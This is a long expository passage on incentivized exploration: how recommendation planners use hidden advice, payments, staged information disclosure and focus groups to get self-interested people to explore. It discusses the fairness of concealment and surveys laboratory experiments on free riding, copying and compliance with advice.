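This works only if the planner and the agents start with the same beliefs, and the agents have no other source of information, reason correctly about what the advice implies, and trust the planner to keep to its policy. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

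| Assumption that fails | What agent 2 thinks on hearing "take option 2" | What agent 2 expects from option 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared beliefs | Option 1 could never have paid less than 0 | 0.45 |
| No outside information | Agent 1 told me that option 1 paid 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct reasoning | The advice has nothing to do with how option 1 turned out | 2 |
| Commitment | The planner really recommends option 2 whenever that is best for 100 later agents, which means up to 4.10 | 1.55 |

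Agent 2 refuses in every case, because option 2 is still worth only 0 on average. A refusal also makes the planner's advice less useful to later agents.

### When agents can see each other

The best policy for the running example can fail if an agent sees even one other agent's choice. Under that policy, agent 3 follows advice to take option 2 because agent 2 may already have tried it and found it better. If agent 3 saw agent 2 take option 1, they would know that nobody had tried option 2 and that option 1 was worth between 1 and 2.46, so they would refuse the advice.

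Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, work out how much of this a planner can tolerate. They add a social network to Kremer and colleagues' model, so that agents can observe their contacts. With N agents, they construct an incentive-compatible scheme that approaches the best possible outcome as N grows, provided that at most N^β agents have more than N^α contacts and

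2α + β < 1

With a million people, setting both exponents to 0.3 would allow 63 of them to have more than 63 contacts each. Setting α to 0.4 and β to 0.1 would allow only three to have more than 251 contacts. The scheme therefore allows for ordinary friendships, but very well-connected people must be rare. These figures are only a rough guide for a network of any particular size, because the condition describes how a network may grow.

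*Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) also studies a queue in which each agent sees both the choice and the reward of the agent just before them. If payoffs are fixed, an agent whose predecessor took option 1 learns exactly what that option is worth. If rewards are noisy, the agent learns little from a single result, and the planner still knows much more.

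### When the planner does not know who has heard what

A planner can still explore when some agents have outside information, if it knows which agents have it. In an example from Chakarov and colleagues, option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, while option 2 is worth 1 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a 50% chance of seeing the full record of earlier choices and results. If the planner can tell which agents have seen the record, it recommends what they would choose anyway and explores through its recommendations to the others.

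The problem is harder if the planner can't tell which agents know option 1's reward. Chakarov and colleagues call this *two-sided information asymmetry*, because the planner and the agent each know something that the other may not. If option 1's reward is above 0.4, an informed agent will refuse option 2. Advice is incentive-compatible only if every agent who might receive it would want to follow it, and any agent might be informed, so the planner would have to recommend option 1 forever. Option 1's reward is above 0.4 in 60% of cases, and in 40% of those option 2 would have been better, by 0.3 on average. Each later agent therefore loses about 0.07 on average, and regret grows in proportion to the number of agents.

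The planner can avoid this by recommending option 2 until somebody tries it, and accepting that some people will ignore the advice. Informed agents take option 1 instead and lose nothing, while uninformed agents follow the advice if they expect to gain from it. For example, the planner can recommend option 2 to agent 2 whenever option 1 paid less than 0.799, and to everyone from agent 3 onwards until somebody takes it. An uninformed agent 3 then gains about 0.03 on average by following the advice. Since half of all agents are uninformed, somebody soon tries option 2, and the planner can then recommend the better option to everyone.

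If every agent saw the record, no advice could help, and the result would be the same as under full disclosure.

Outside information also makes it harder to predict behaviour. Earlier agents may have acted on information that later agents don't have, so a later agent can't always work out how likely it is that somebody has explored. Chakarov and colleagues therefore assume only that agents avoid *dominated* options. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good on average in every scenario the agent considers possible, and better in at least one. The planner's messages must lead to enough exploration whichever undominated options agents choose.

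A recommendation alone may no longer be the best message. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5 and option 2 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so agent 1 might take either. If agent 1 takes option 2, the planner tells agent 2 the result. If agent 1 takes option 1, the planner sends agent 2 a random number between 0.5 and 1. An agent 2 who receives the number 0.8 can't tell whether it is a real result. Option 2 is better than option 1 if the number is real and equally good on average if it isn't, so agent 2 takes option 2.

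Some undominated choices prevent learning altogether. Suppose one of options 1 and 2 gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0, but agents have no agreed probabilities for which is which. Option 3 gives either 0.25 or 0.55, with equal probability. Obedient agents would quickly find the best option by following the planner's requests. But agents who may take any undominated option could all stay with option 3 forever, even if it gives 0.25, because either of the others might give 0.

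A little inertia can have the same effect. Suppose agents don't switch options for an expected gain of less than 0.1. Option 1 pays 1 or 0 with even odds, and option 2 pays 0.45 or 0.525 with even odds. Their expected payoffs differ by less than 0.1, so even if option 1 pays 1, everyone might take option 2 and never find out. Chakarov and colleagues prove that no policy can rule this out.

Outside information can also help a planner. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021), a recommender learns what users know by watching what they do after hearing its advice. A driver who ignores the suggested route, for example, may know about roadworks. But if the recommender always names one choice, users start to follow it blindly before it has learned what they know, and it can then learn nothing more from their choices. Komiyama and Noda find that the recommender learns much faster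 if it makes no recommendation when it expects several options to be about equally good.

### When the planner does not know what people believe

Ramalingam and colleagues drop the assumption of shared beliefs and rely instead on people's uncertainty about their place in the queue. Their method uses a link between incentive compatibility and *swap regret*, a standard measure of how well an algorithm performs. Swap regret compares the planner's recommendations with the best rule for replacing each one, such as "when told to take option 2, take option 1 instead, and otherwise obey", whereas ordinary regret compares them with always taking the same option.

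Suppose the planner has advised 1,000 agents and all of them obeyed.

| Recommendation | Number of agents | Average reward | Average reward from the other option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Option 2 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The best rule replaces only the advice to take option 2. It would have gained 0.03 for each of the 400 agents who got that advice, so total swap regret is 12, or 0.012 per agent. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the 1,000 agents can therefore expect to gain 0.03 by disobeying when the planner tells them to take option 2. This is the swap regret per agent, 0.012, divided by the 40% chance of getting that advice.

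If the algorithm making the recommendations has no swap regret, nobody in this position could gain by disobeying them. Some algorithms have low swap regret for every possible sequence of rewards, so the argument works whatever agents believe about the options, even if those beliefs are wrong.

Dividing by the chance of each recommendation causes a problem when that chance is small. If the planner recommended option 2 to only one agent in 1,000, that advice could be terrible and still add almost nothing to swap regret. Agents must therefore believe that each option has a real chance of being clearly the best, so that they expect a good algorithm to recommend each option fairly often.

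Ramalingam and colleagues prove that following the advice is an *approximate Bayes Nash equilibrium*. If everyone else obeys, no agent expects to gain more than a small amount, ε, by disobeying. For example, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that agents believe the options' averages never change and each of two options has at least a 20% chance of beating the other by 0.2 or more. If agents could be anywhere in a stretch of 10,000 places and swap regret there is 0.01 per agent, the theorem limits ε to about 0.064. With a stretch of a million places and swap regret of 0.001, the limit is about 0.005.

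This is weaker than exact incentive compatibility. Someone who could gain 0.064 by disobeying might well do so. If many people did, the algorithm would not get the results it needs and the guarantee would no longer hold.

People may need to be uncertain over more places than the roughly √T in the headline condition, which ignores logarithms and constants. The paper's algorithm has a regret of order √(TK ln(TK)) over any stretch of the queue, where K is the number of options. For a million agents and two options, this is about 5,400 times an unspecified constant, so the bound is uninformative for a stretch of 1,000 places. If the planner knows that people's uncertainty spans 1,000 places, tuning the algorithm to stretches of that length reduces the 5,400 to about 120. But the algorithm then loses its general guarantee of low regret over the whole queue.

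### Showing people real results instead

People may distrust advice that comes without evidence, or dislike the idea that the planner has singled them out to explore. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the planner therefore shows each agent the true choices and results of some earlier agents instead of giving advice.

Two rules make it safe to take these results at face value. The planner decides who will see whose results before anyone arrives, so it can't select results that favour one option. And anyone who sees an agent's result also sees everything that agent saw, so they don't have to guess why the agent chose what it did.

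Agents don't need to calculate like Bayesians either. Once they have enough results for an option, their estimate of it must be close to the average of those results, but they can be somewhat optimistic or pessimistic. They must also be willing to give an option with no results a reasonable score.

The planner's promise is also easier to check. An auditor could ask two agents what they saw and confirm that the later one saw everything the earlier one did, plus the earlier one's result. Immorlica and colleagues argue that recommendation algorithms are much harder to audit because their code is often hard to separate from the rest of a company's systems.

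### Focus groups

The simplest design splits the first agents into many small *focus groups*. Each member sees only the results of earlier members in their group. Once the groups have finished, everyone else sees the whole record.

The groups explore because some of their first members have bad luck. Suppose option 1 succeeds 60% of the time, and agents expect an option with no results to succeed 50% of the time. In a group of two, the first member takes option 1, and the second takes option 2 if the first one failed, so 40% of groups produce a result for option 2. For a million agents, the paper's formula gives about 24,000 groups, or 48,000 people, who would produce about 9,600 results for option 2. Each of them took the option that looked best on the evidence they had, so nobody knowingly made a sacrifice.

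As with the separate laboratories, one group's bad luck doesn't spread to the others, but here the planner also makes sure everyone's results are eventually combined.

Regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, as it is for explore-first, which also fixes the amount of exploration in advance.

### Aggregators and interlaced levels

Adding a middle level of *aggregators* makes exploration depend on the results, even though the planner still decides in advance who sees what. The planner sorts the focus groups into bundles. Each bundle has its own aggregators, who see only that bundle's results, and everyone after them sees the full history.

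Suppose each bundle contains 1,000 results for each option, and both options succeed about half the time. If their success rates differ by 0.1, the worse option looks better in only about four bundles in a million, so practically all aggregators take the better one. If the rates differ by 0.01, the worse option looks better in about a third of bundles, and the aggregators who see those bundles take it. Both options then get many more results, which later agents need to tell them apart. Aggregators therefore explore when the options are close and rarely otherwise, even though each takes the option that looks better.

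Adding levels makes it possible to detect smaller differences. If each group of aggregators had its own separate groups on the level below, the number of focus groups would grow exponentially with the number of levels, so Immorlica and colleagues reuse results through *interlaced* levels. They give each group two labels, and group (u, v) sees the results of every group on the level below whose first label is v. Groups with different second labels therefore see different results from the level just below, so bad luck in one set doesn't mislead them all. They may see the same results from lower levels, but the groups there are much smaller and have little influence.

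| Number of levels | Order of regret | Value for a million agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (focus groups only) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 (with aggregators) | T^(4/7) | 2,683 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,585 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| About log log T | √T | 1,000 |

With enough levels, regret grows at the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. Another version of the design also has much lower regret when one option is clearly better. In that version, every agent sees a substantial part of the record so far.

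These rates leave out very large constants. With the numbers used in the proof for three levels, the queue would need more than 10^24 people just to fit the aggregators. A practical version would have to use far smaller groups than the theorem requires. The design that uses only focus groups doesn't have this problem.

All these designs depend on keeping groups apart at the start. If everyone can see what the first few agents did, perhaps because they are celebrities, those agents may settle on the worse option by bad luck and everyone else may follow. In the paper's example, the number of visible agents needed for this is a constant times √(log T), where T is the total number of agents. For a million agents, √(log T) is less than 4. Ordinary friendships do less damage, since the guarantee for focus groups still holds when members see some outsiders, as long as the outsiders don't outnumber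 the group and no two groups see the same ones.

### Closing the channel for a while

Hu and Duan (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms*, limit when people can share results instead of separating them into groups. The platform announces the schedule in advance. Agents stay for many periods and choose among many options, each with a fixed value.

Myopic agents try new options until they know of one that is better than average. If they can always share, everyone stops searching as soon as one person finds such an option. If the platform blocks sharing at first, each agent has to find their own, so the group has a better selection to choose from when sharing begins.

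For example, suppose there are two agents, and each option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Blocking communication in the first period lowers each agent's average payoff in the second by 0.083, because an agent who made a bad choice can't copy the other. But the extra search raises that average by 0.021 in each later period, so blocking is worthwhile if the agents stay for at least seven periods.

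Agents who care about their own future rewards do better if others keep searching, so in Hu and Duan's equilibrium they hide what they have found until the last chance to share it. Everyone then searches alone for too long, which leads to too much exploration. A planner can correct this by allowing sharing only once, at a well-chosen time. Agents then have no reason to hold anything back, and they search less beforehand because they expect to learn from others.

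Hu and Duan test this in a simulation based on ratings of 825 hotels in Athens. Over 50 days, a single sharing day raised the average guest's total reward by at least 12% compared with a platform that was always open. The ratings are real, but the guests' behavior is simulated. The comparison assumes that guests on an open platform would all keep their reviews secret until almost the last day, whereas real review sites receive reviews all the time. It also assumes that guests tell the truth on the sharing day, although they gain nothing by doing so, and that they can't share information anywhere else.

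## Should explorers be paid, and who bears the cost if they are not?

A planner can also get people to explore by paying them. If a customer expects a value of 5 from a popular camera and 3 from a new one, a discount worth 2 makes up the difference. Unlike advice, payment works even when everyone can see the full record. It also works in cases where no advice could, such as when option 1 is certain to be worth more than option 2's prior mean. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) notes that payments, where regulation and ethics allow them, can avoid the exponentially long initial phase that persuasion sometimes needs.

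### What a budget can buy

In 2014, Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg worked out how much exploration a given budget can buy. In their model, myopic agents see all past results and take the option with the highest expected reward plus payment. Each period counts γ times as much as the one before. *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) mentions bird surveys that need volunteers in places with few sightings and funding agencies that want riskier research.

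Let b be the planner's budget and ρ the total reward it can guarantee, both as shares of the first best. As Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, states the result, a planner can achieve this combination in every problem if and only if

√b + √(1 − ρ) ≥ √γ

If γ is 0.9, this gives:

| Budget, as a share of the first best | Reward the planner can guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% |
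| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

The first payments bring the largest gains. *Risky Business* (Concialdi, 2015) gives the example of spending 20% to guarantee 80%, which fits the formula when γ is 0.8.

To see where the 60% comes from, suppose a safe option always pays 1 per period, and there is an endless supply of untested options. Each untested option has a one-in-a-million chance of being good, in which case it pays 250,000 every period. Otherwise it never pays anything, so an agent expects 0.25 per period from it. Selfish agents always take the safe option, for a discounted total of 10. A planner who could give orders would have everyone try new options until one paid off. Each trial is worth 2.5 on average, counting later periods, so the expected discounted total is 25.

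Persuading one agent to explore costs 0.75. A budget of 2.5, or 10% of the first best of 25, is enough to pay a third of all agents. The planner then gets a third of 25 plus two-thirds of 10, which is 15, or 60% of the first best.

The policy behind the general result also picks agents at random, offering some of them enough to take the planner's choice and the rest nothing. Unpaid agents take the option that looks best now, so they expect a higher reward than the planner's choice would have given them. If the planner pays half of the agents, this extra reward covers the payments on average, and the remaining loss comes from exploring half as fast. With γ at 0.9, the planner can guarantee 55% of the first best after subtracting all payments.

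### When people value money differently or explore anyway

A professional photographer may need a much larger discount than an amateur to try an unproven camera. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends the model to such differences. Suppose half of a shop's customers are amateurs who would try the camera for $10 off, and half are professionals who would need $40 off. The shop wants three-quarters of all customers to try it. If it can tell the groups apart, it offers $10 to every amateur and $40 to half of the professionals, at an average cost of $15 per customer. If it can't, it has to offer $40 to a random half of all customers and $10 to the rest, which raises the average cost to $22.50.

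Han and colleagues prove that better information about customers never weakens what the planner can guarantee. But the people who will accept the smallest payments are those who value money most, often because they have little of it, so a planner that minimises its costs will tend to send poorer people to the uncertain options.

Payments can be much smaller if some agents explore without them. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) assumes that each option is the favourite of at least a share p of agents. The planner pays only for options that agents have rarely chosen and are unlikely to choose next. Total payments then have a limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents. The limit can be very large because it includes a factor of e^(2/p), about 485 million if p is 10%. It is much lower if the planner knows p or if agents' tastes fall into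 distinct types.

People who stay for a long time also explore for their own benefit. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that wants to find the product that suits its users best on average. The company watches its users for the first half of the available time, then pays them in the second half for any trials it still needs. Patient users might refuse a bonus in the hope of a larger one, so the company never makes another offer to anyone who refuses. With enough users, the company pays almost nothing.

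Paying explorers may not always be worthwhile. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) gives a method whose total payments grow more slowly than the number of users. But greedy choice without payments also worked well on real data, though it did consistently worse in some artificial cases.

### Why the second agent should get the whole budget

Kremer and colleagues argue that a planner who can combine payments with advice should spend all the money on agent 2. In the running example, agent 1 has received a reward r between −1 and 5 from option 1, and option 2's prior mean reward is 0. If agent 2 knows that r is 3, the planner must pay them 3 to try option 2.

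The planner can pay explorers less by hiding r. Suppose it recommends option 2 whenever r is at most 3. An agent who gets this advice expects 1 from option 1, so a payment of 1 is enough. For a cut-off i of at least 1, the payment is (i − 1)/2. The planner must pay the same amount every time it recommends option 2, because a payment that rose with r would reveal r.

| Agent 2 explores if r is at most | Payment per recommendation, r hidden | Average cost, r hidden | Average cost, r disclosed |
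| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4.10 (best for 100 later agents) | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.08 |

Hiding r always saves one-twelfth, or about 0.08, which is what agent 2 would gain under full disclosure by avoiding option 1 when it is bad.

Money does the most good when the planner spends it early, because more people can then use the result. If the planner spends an average of 0.5 on agent 2, agents 2 and 3 can together cover every value of r up to 3.71, compared with 3.47 if it spends the same amount on agent 3.

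Payment adds little to the total reward here because free advice already works well. With 1,000 later agents, paying agent 2 to explore every time costs 2 and raises the total by only about 0.2. Payment mainly changes who bears the cost of exploring. Agents 3 to 5 average 2.6 instead of 2, agent 2 still gets 2 including the payment, and whoever funds the budget pays for the exploration.

### Can a planner tell whether it got what it paid for?

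Che and Hörner leave payments out of their model for two reasons. First, genuine exploration is hard to verify, since someone paid to stream a film can leave it running in an empty room, and someone paid to review it can do so without watching. Second, payment may attract an unrepresentative group of reviewers, whose opinions then mislead everyone else. Che and Hörner also observe that platforms rarely pay people to stream films or music or to give feedback on them.

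A related problem arises when the planner sees only the result. A funding agency may be unable to tell whether a scientist made a discovery through an ambitious plan or by luck. Han and colleagues show that payments based only on results cannot get agents to make the best choices.

These objections are weaker when the platform can observe the choice itself. A navigation app can measure a driver's speed on the new road without asking for an opinion. A hotel or restaurant booking is some evidence of a real visit. Che and Hörner cite a restaurant site that gives discounts to verified diners who write reviews. They also cite a finding that Expedia, which requires reviewers to verify their stay, had fewer false reviews than TripAdvisor, which had no such requirement. They mention other work on designing payments that reward honest reviews.

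Verification doesn't make the reviewers representative. But unpaid explorers are often unrepresentative too, because they include fans who will try anything of a certain kind. Random offers help only if people with different tastes are about equally likely to accept.

### What the planner knows about the explorer's loss

If explorers are not paid, they bear the loss from exploring. Whether the planner treats them badly depends partly on whose information we use to measure that loss.

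Suppose option 1 has yielded 4.9 in the running example, and the threshold policy has the planner tell agent 6 to be the first to try option 2. Agent 6 has good reason to obey, because there is a 77% chance that such advice reflects an earlier trial in which option 2 did better. But the planner knows that agent 6 is giving up a certain 4.9 for an option that yields 0 on average. Incentive compatibility guarantees only that the advice is good given what agent 6 knows.

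*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) argues that users could reasonably see this as a betrayal of trust. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use everything they know in the client's interest. Applied fully, that standard would permit only greedy behaviour, so the paper proposes two weaker ones. Both compare the planner's advice with the agent's default, the option the agent would take without advice.

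Under the stricter rule, the planner never recommends an option that it expects to be worse than the default. Suppose three options have prior means of 15, 10 and 5, and the third can yield up to 10. Option 1, the default, turns out to yield 3, and option 2 yields 7. Greedy agents would stay with option 2. The planner may still send someone to option 3, because its prior mean of 5 is higher than the 3 that person would get from the default.

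The looser rule allows a lottery whose average reward is at least as high as the default's. If option 1 yields a reward of 8 and nobody has tried the others, the planner can send an agent to option 2 with probability 60% and to option 3 with probability 40%, for an average of 8. The planner expects option 3 to be worse than the default, but the lottery as a whole is fair even to an agent who draws it. Bahar and colleagues develop their main method for this rule, and they also adapt the method so that selfish agents will follow its advice.

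### What protection costs in learning

With only two options, neither rule allows more exploration than full disclosure, because the planner has no third option to make up for a bad one. In the running example with 1,000 later agents, regret would be about 100 times as high as under the threshold policy.

With more options, the loss depends on the problem. Bahar and colleagues construct cases with ten options and rewards from 0 to 10 in which the first best is at least 6.3 times what the looser rule can achieve. In a milder case, each option except the default is equally likely to give any whole-number reward in that range, and the default looks only slightly better. The first best is then at most 8/7 of what the looser rule achieves.

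Paying explorers can protect them without giving up this learning. If the planner tells agent 2 that option 1 yielded r and then pays them r to try option 2, it expects them to do no worse than their default.

### When one group explores for another

Exploration can also affect groups differently. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two bridges to the same destination. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one minority driver in 20 can use either.

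An optimistic algorithm sends drivers who have a choice to whichever bridge it has less data on, unless that bridge looks clearly worse. When it serves everyone, it has far more data on the top bridge, so it tends to send drivers who have a choice to the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would tend to send those drivers to the top one. The majority's presence therefore hurts the minority if the top bridge is faster and helps it if the bottom bridge is faster.

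In the harmful case, the minority's regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the total number of drivers, but it would stay bounded if the algorithm served only the minority. Ignoring the majority's data would instead do harm when the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, with and without the majority's data.

The harm in this example is small. With a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and the bridges differ by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if all 2,500 took the worse bridge, they would lose 2.5 in total. The example proves that more data can hurt a group, but not that the harm is large in practice.

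Raghavan and colleagues also treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Greedy choice removes that burden, and when people's circumstances vary enough for it to learn well, it also nearly removes the harm to the minority.

### Is it right to conceal who is exploring?

The planner in these models makes its policy public but conceals who is exploring. Someone who does not know their place in the queue would agree to that policy in advance, because it gives them the highest expected reward. Concealment can also be fair over time if the same people keep returning. A commuter who loses ten minutes exploring one day may gain far more on other days from what other explorers find.

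This defence is weaker for people who know they are early, since agents 2 to 5 in the running example gain nothing on average from the planner's information. It is also weaker for a one-time, high-stakes decision, such as a choice of surgery, because the patient may never benefit from anyone else's trial. Bahar and colleagues accept that the full fiduciary standard may be impossible to relax in banking or health care.

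Real platforms may also conceal the policy. TripAdvisor keeps its ranking formula secret, and a driver who believes an app always shows the fastest known route hasn't agreed to explore. Users may object when they find out. Che and Hörner mention a lawsuit, settled for $13 million, alleging that LinkedIn used members' email address books to send repeated invitations in their names. That case involved unwanted messages rather than exploration, but it shows that vague consent may not satisfy users.

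The main argument for concealment is that people would otherwise explore too little, but a planner with money can pay them to explore instead. In the running example, the planner can tell agent 2 everything and still get them to explore every time by paying an average of 2.08. Spread over 1,000 later agents, this costs about 0.002 per agent, and each of them gains 0.35 compared with full disclosure without payment. The cost would be higher if results were noisy and the planner needed many explorers. The planner would also have to check that explorers had really tried the option.

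## Do real people explore too little, and do they follow such advice?

Experiments have tested parts of this theory on real people. They provide a fair amount of evidence on how much people explore when they can learn from one another, but much less on whether people follow advice to explore.

### People explore less when others can do it for them

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, gave 100 people at an Australian university a version of the oil companies' problem. Players in groups of two or three could switch at any moment between a safe option, which paid 10 points a second, and a risky one. The risky option was equally likely to be good or bad. If it was good, it paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. If it was bad, it paid nothing. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average. Players could see the choices and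 payoffs of the others in their group.

In half of the groups, the risky option was good for every member or bad for every member, so they could learn from one another's trials. In the other groups, each member's risky option was good or bad independently, so other people's results were no use. A player who can't learn from others should explore until the chance that the option is good falls to 23%. A planner would have a pair with a shared option continue until the chance falls to 10%, and a group of three until it falls to 5%.

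The table shows how much of the time people explored before anyone's success settled the question for them.

| Chance that the risky option is good | Best choice for someone alone | Pairs, independent options | Pairs, shared option | Threes, independent options | Threes, shared option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above about 36% | Explore | 90% | 68% | 93% | 63% |
| 23% to about 35% | Explore | 78% | 51% | 78% | 51% |
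| Below 23% (longest game only) | Stop | 66% | 51% | 76% | 33% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence of free riding. People's own prospects were the same in both kinds of group, but they explored much less when they could learn the answer from someone else's trial. They also explored less in the top row, where exploring was a player's best choice whatever the others did. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that these players meant to free-ride later, when it would have benefited them, but misjudged the timing.

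In the bottom row, people explored more than selfish players should. Concern for others probably doesn't explain this, because people whose trials helped nobody explored even more. People seem to have reacted too weakly to bad news, so they explored too little early on and too much later. These errors roughly cancelled out for pairs with a shared option, who explored 59% of the time overall, close to the 60% to 61% that theory predicts for selfish players in these particular games.

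Turn-taking was common. In pairs with a shared option, exactly one person was exploring for 63% of the time before the first success, compared with 20% when the options were independent.

Despite the free riding, being able to learn from others raised average earnings by 20% in pairs and 45% in groups of three. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that a player could expect 1,621 points alone, between 1,688 and 1,699 in a selfish pair, and 1,715 in a pair directed by a planner. Selfish pairs should therefore keep most of the gain from sharing information. The loss from selfishness can be far larger when many people choose one after another.

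People may also explore too little for their own good. Hoelzemann and Klein cite experiments by Anderson and by Hudja and Woods in which people working alone explored less than they should have. Anderson attributes this partly to a dislike of unknown odds. But *The Choices of Others* (Bigoni, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the wider evidence that people on their own usually come close to the best strategy, and that some explore too much.

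### People copy at the wrong times

Seeing what someone else has found can stop people from searching, even when they would benefit from searching more. In an online experiment reported in *Social information can undermine individual performance in exploration-exploitation tasks* (Yahosseini, Reijula and colleagues, 2018), 322 people played farmers for 30 rounds. In each round, they could plant a new crop, their own best crop so far or, in most versions, the best crop an earlier participant had found. Crops were worth between 1 and 100 points, and a new one averaged about 20.

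People who could copy tried new crops in 8.1 rounds on average, compared with 10 for those who could not. They copied most in the first few rounds, before they knew whether the other person's crop was good. Those who saw a crop worth between 21 and 31 points ended up with less than people who saw nothing.

The break-even rule shows how many points early copying can lose. Suppose the other person's crop pays 26. Someone who tries a new crop in the first round gives up about 6 points on average. But the chance that the new crop is better adds an average of 5.3 points to each of the 29 later rounds, or about 154 in total. Participants couldn't do this calculation exactly, because they knew only the range of payoffs and that most crops paid little. Still, they hardly adjusted their exploration to the payoff of the other person's crop, trying new crops in 7.8 rounds when it paid 16 and in 7.5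 rounds when it paid 56.

Bigoni and colleagues found the opposite mistake. Their participants chose between two options of unknown quality, and could inspect one for free and then pay to inspect the other. Before starting, some of them saw which option another person had chosen, but not whether that person had inspected both. The other person might have compared the two, so the best strategy was always to inspect that person's choice first. These participants did so only about 70% of the time, and this failure to copy was their most costly mistake.

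After copying, participants should have paid for a second inspection only if the first option was middling and the inspection was cheap. If the first option was very good, there was little to gain, and if it was very bad, the other person must have rejected something even worse. Participants paid for the second inspection in 72% of the cases where they should have and in 20% of the cases where they should not have.

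People copied too much when many untried options remained, and too little when the other person's choice was the best available clue. Both experiments compare how people searched with what would have been best for them individually. They don't measure the loss to the group, because later participants could not use what these people discovered.

Bigoni and colleagues also varied how participants were matched with the person they observed. When participants could choose that person from a group of four, they copied more than 80% of the time. When they saw ratings of all four but the computer picked one at random, copying fell to 50–60%, because some were matched with someone poorly rated. A planner who lets people choose their sources might therefore gain their trust, but would lose the separation that focus groups depend on.

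*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports an experiment in which copying also narrowed the search of AI agents. Ten agents running the same small language model chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and in some groups they could look up another agent's last choice and payoff. With one of the three models, GPT-OSS-20B, the option an agent copied was better than anything it had found alone in 93% of cases, but these groups tried far fewer options and earned 21% less than groups of agents who worked alone. With the other two models, copying made no clear difference to earnings. In a further test, the experimenters blocked copying in 15% of turns and made agents try something new. This widened the search of the GPT-OSS agents, but no model gained a reliable advantage over solo agents under the same rule. A simple optimistic algorithm did earn more when it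 could copy, so the information itself was useful.

### Do people follow advice meant to help the group?

No laboratory or field experiment appears to test incentive-compatible exploration directly. A direct test would compare full disclosure with advice from a planner that learns from people's results and mixes in some exploration. Existing experiments cover only parts of such a test.

The largest is by Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the ‘Greater Good’*, who put 2,600 online participants into groups of four. Each group had two options, with room for two people in each. Participants knew what they would get from one option, but only the possible payoffs and their odds for the other. The experiment had three information conditions:

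- In the full-information condition, participants also learned exactly what the second option would pay them.
- In the no-information condition, they learned nothing more.
- In the recommendation condition, a computer that knew everyone's payoffs privately told each person which option to choose. Participants knew that it was trying to maximise the group's total.

Everyone then stated a preference. The computer went through the group in random order and gave each person their preferred option if there was still room.

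About 71.5% of participants chose the option the computer recommended. In some versions of the task, following the advice was also best for the participant, given what they knew. Theory predicts that everyone would follow it in those versions, but some didn't. Dasgupta and colleagues show that neither risk aversion nor concern for others would have made this advice unattractive, though people who gave too much weight to their initial beliefs might have rejected it.

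In other versions, the advice was good for the group but bad for the participant, and 38.0% still followed it. Most of them seem to have misunderstood the task, judging by their mistakes on a comprehension quiz, and only a few were deliberately helping the group. A planner therefore couldn't count on people who understood their situation better to follow such advice.

Recommendations did not produce higher total payoffs than full information, and the improvement over no information was not statistically significant.

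This experiment tests whether people can work out when to follow bare advice, in this case about how to share out limited places. More than a quarter of participants did not follow the computer's advice. Participants chose at the same time and could not see one another's choices, so nobody explored for anyone else's benefit. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would accept a small risk of being an explorer in return for advice based on earlier trials.

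Partial compliance would slow exploration in the running example but not stop it. Suppose each agent has a 71.5% chance of following advice to take option 2, regardless of option 1's payoff. Agent 3 then knows that agent 2 may have ignored the advice, so the expected gain from informed advice falls from 0.42 to 0.30. As a result, the planner can ask agent 3 to be the first to try option 2 only if option 1's payoff was at most 2.15, instead of 2.46.

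People may also dislike getting advice privately. Dasgupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Ziegler in which people followed private signals less often than public ones, partly because they disliked complexity and being treated differently from others. This could be a problem for hidden exploration.

### When most people comply and the result is still worse

On a congested road, a few people who ignore advice can undo the benefit of everyone else following it. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, tested this with groups of five. Each person chose between a shared resource that paid less as more people used it and an alternative that was equally likely to be good or bad. When the alternative was bad, the group did best if two people used the shared resource.

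A planner who knew whether the alternative was good sent each person a private recommendation. About 75% of participants complied. Yet when the alternative was bad, the average number of people using the shared resource rose from 1.73 to 2.49, and the group was worse off than without advice. Lu's explanation is that some people told to stay away gambled that the others would obey and leave the resource uncrowded. About 27% of those with only partial information used it anyway.

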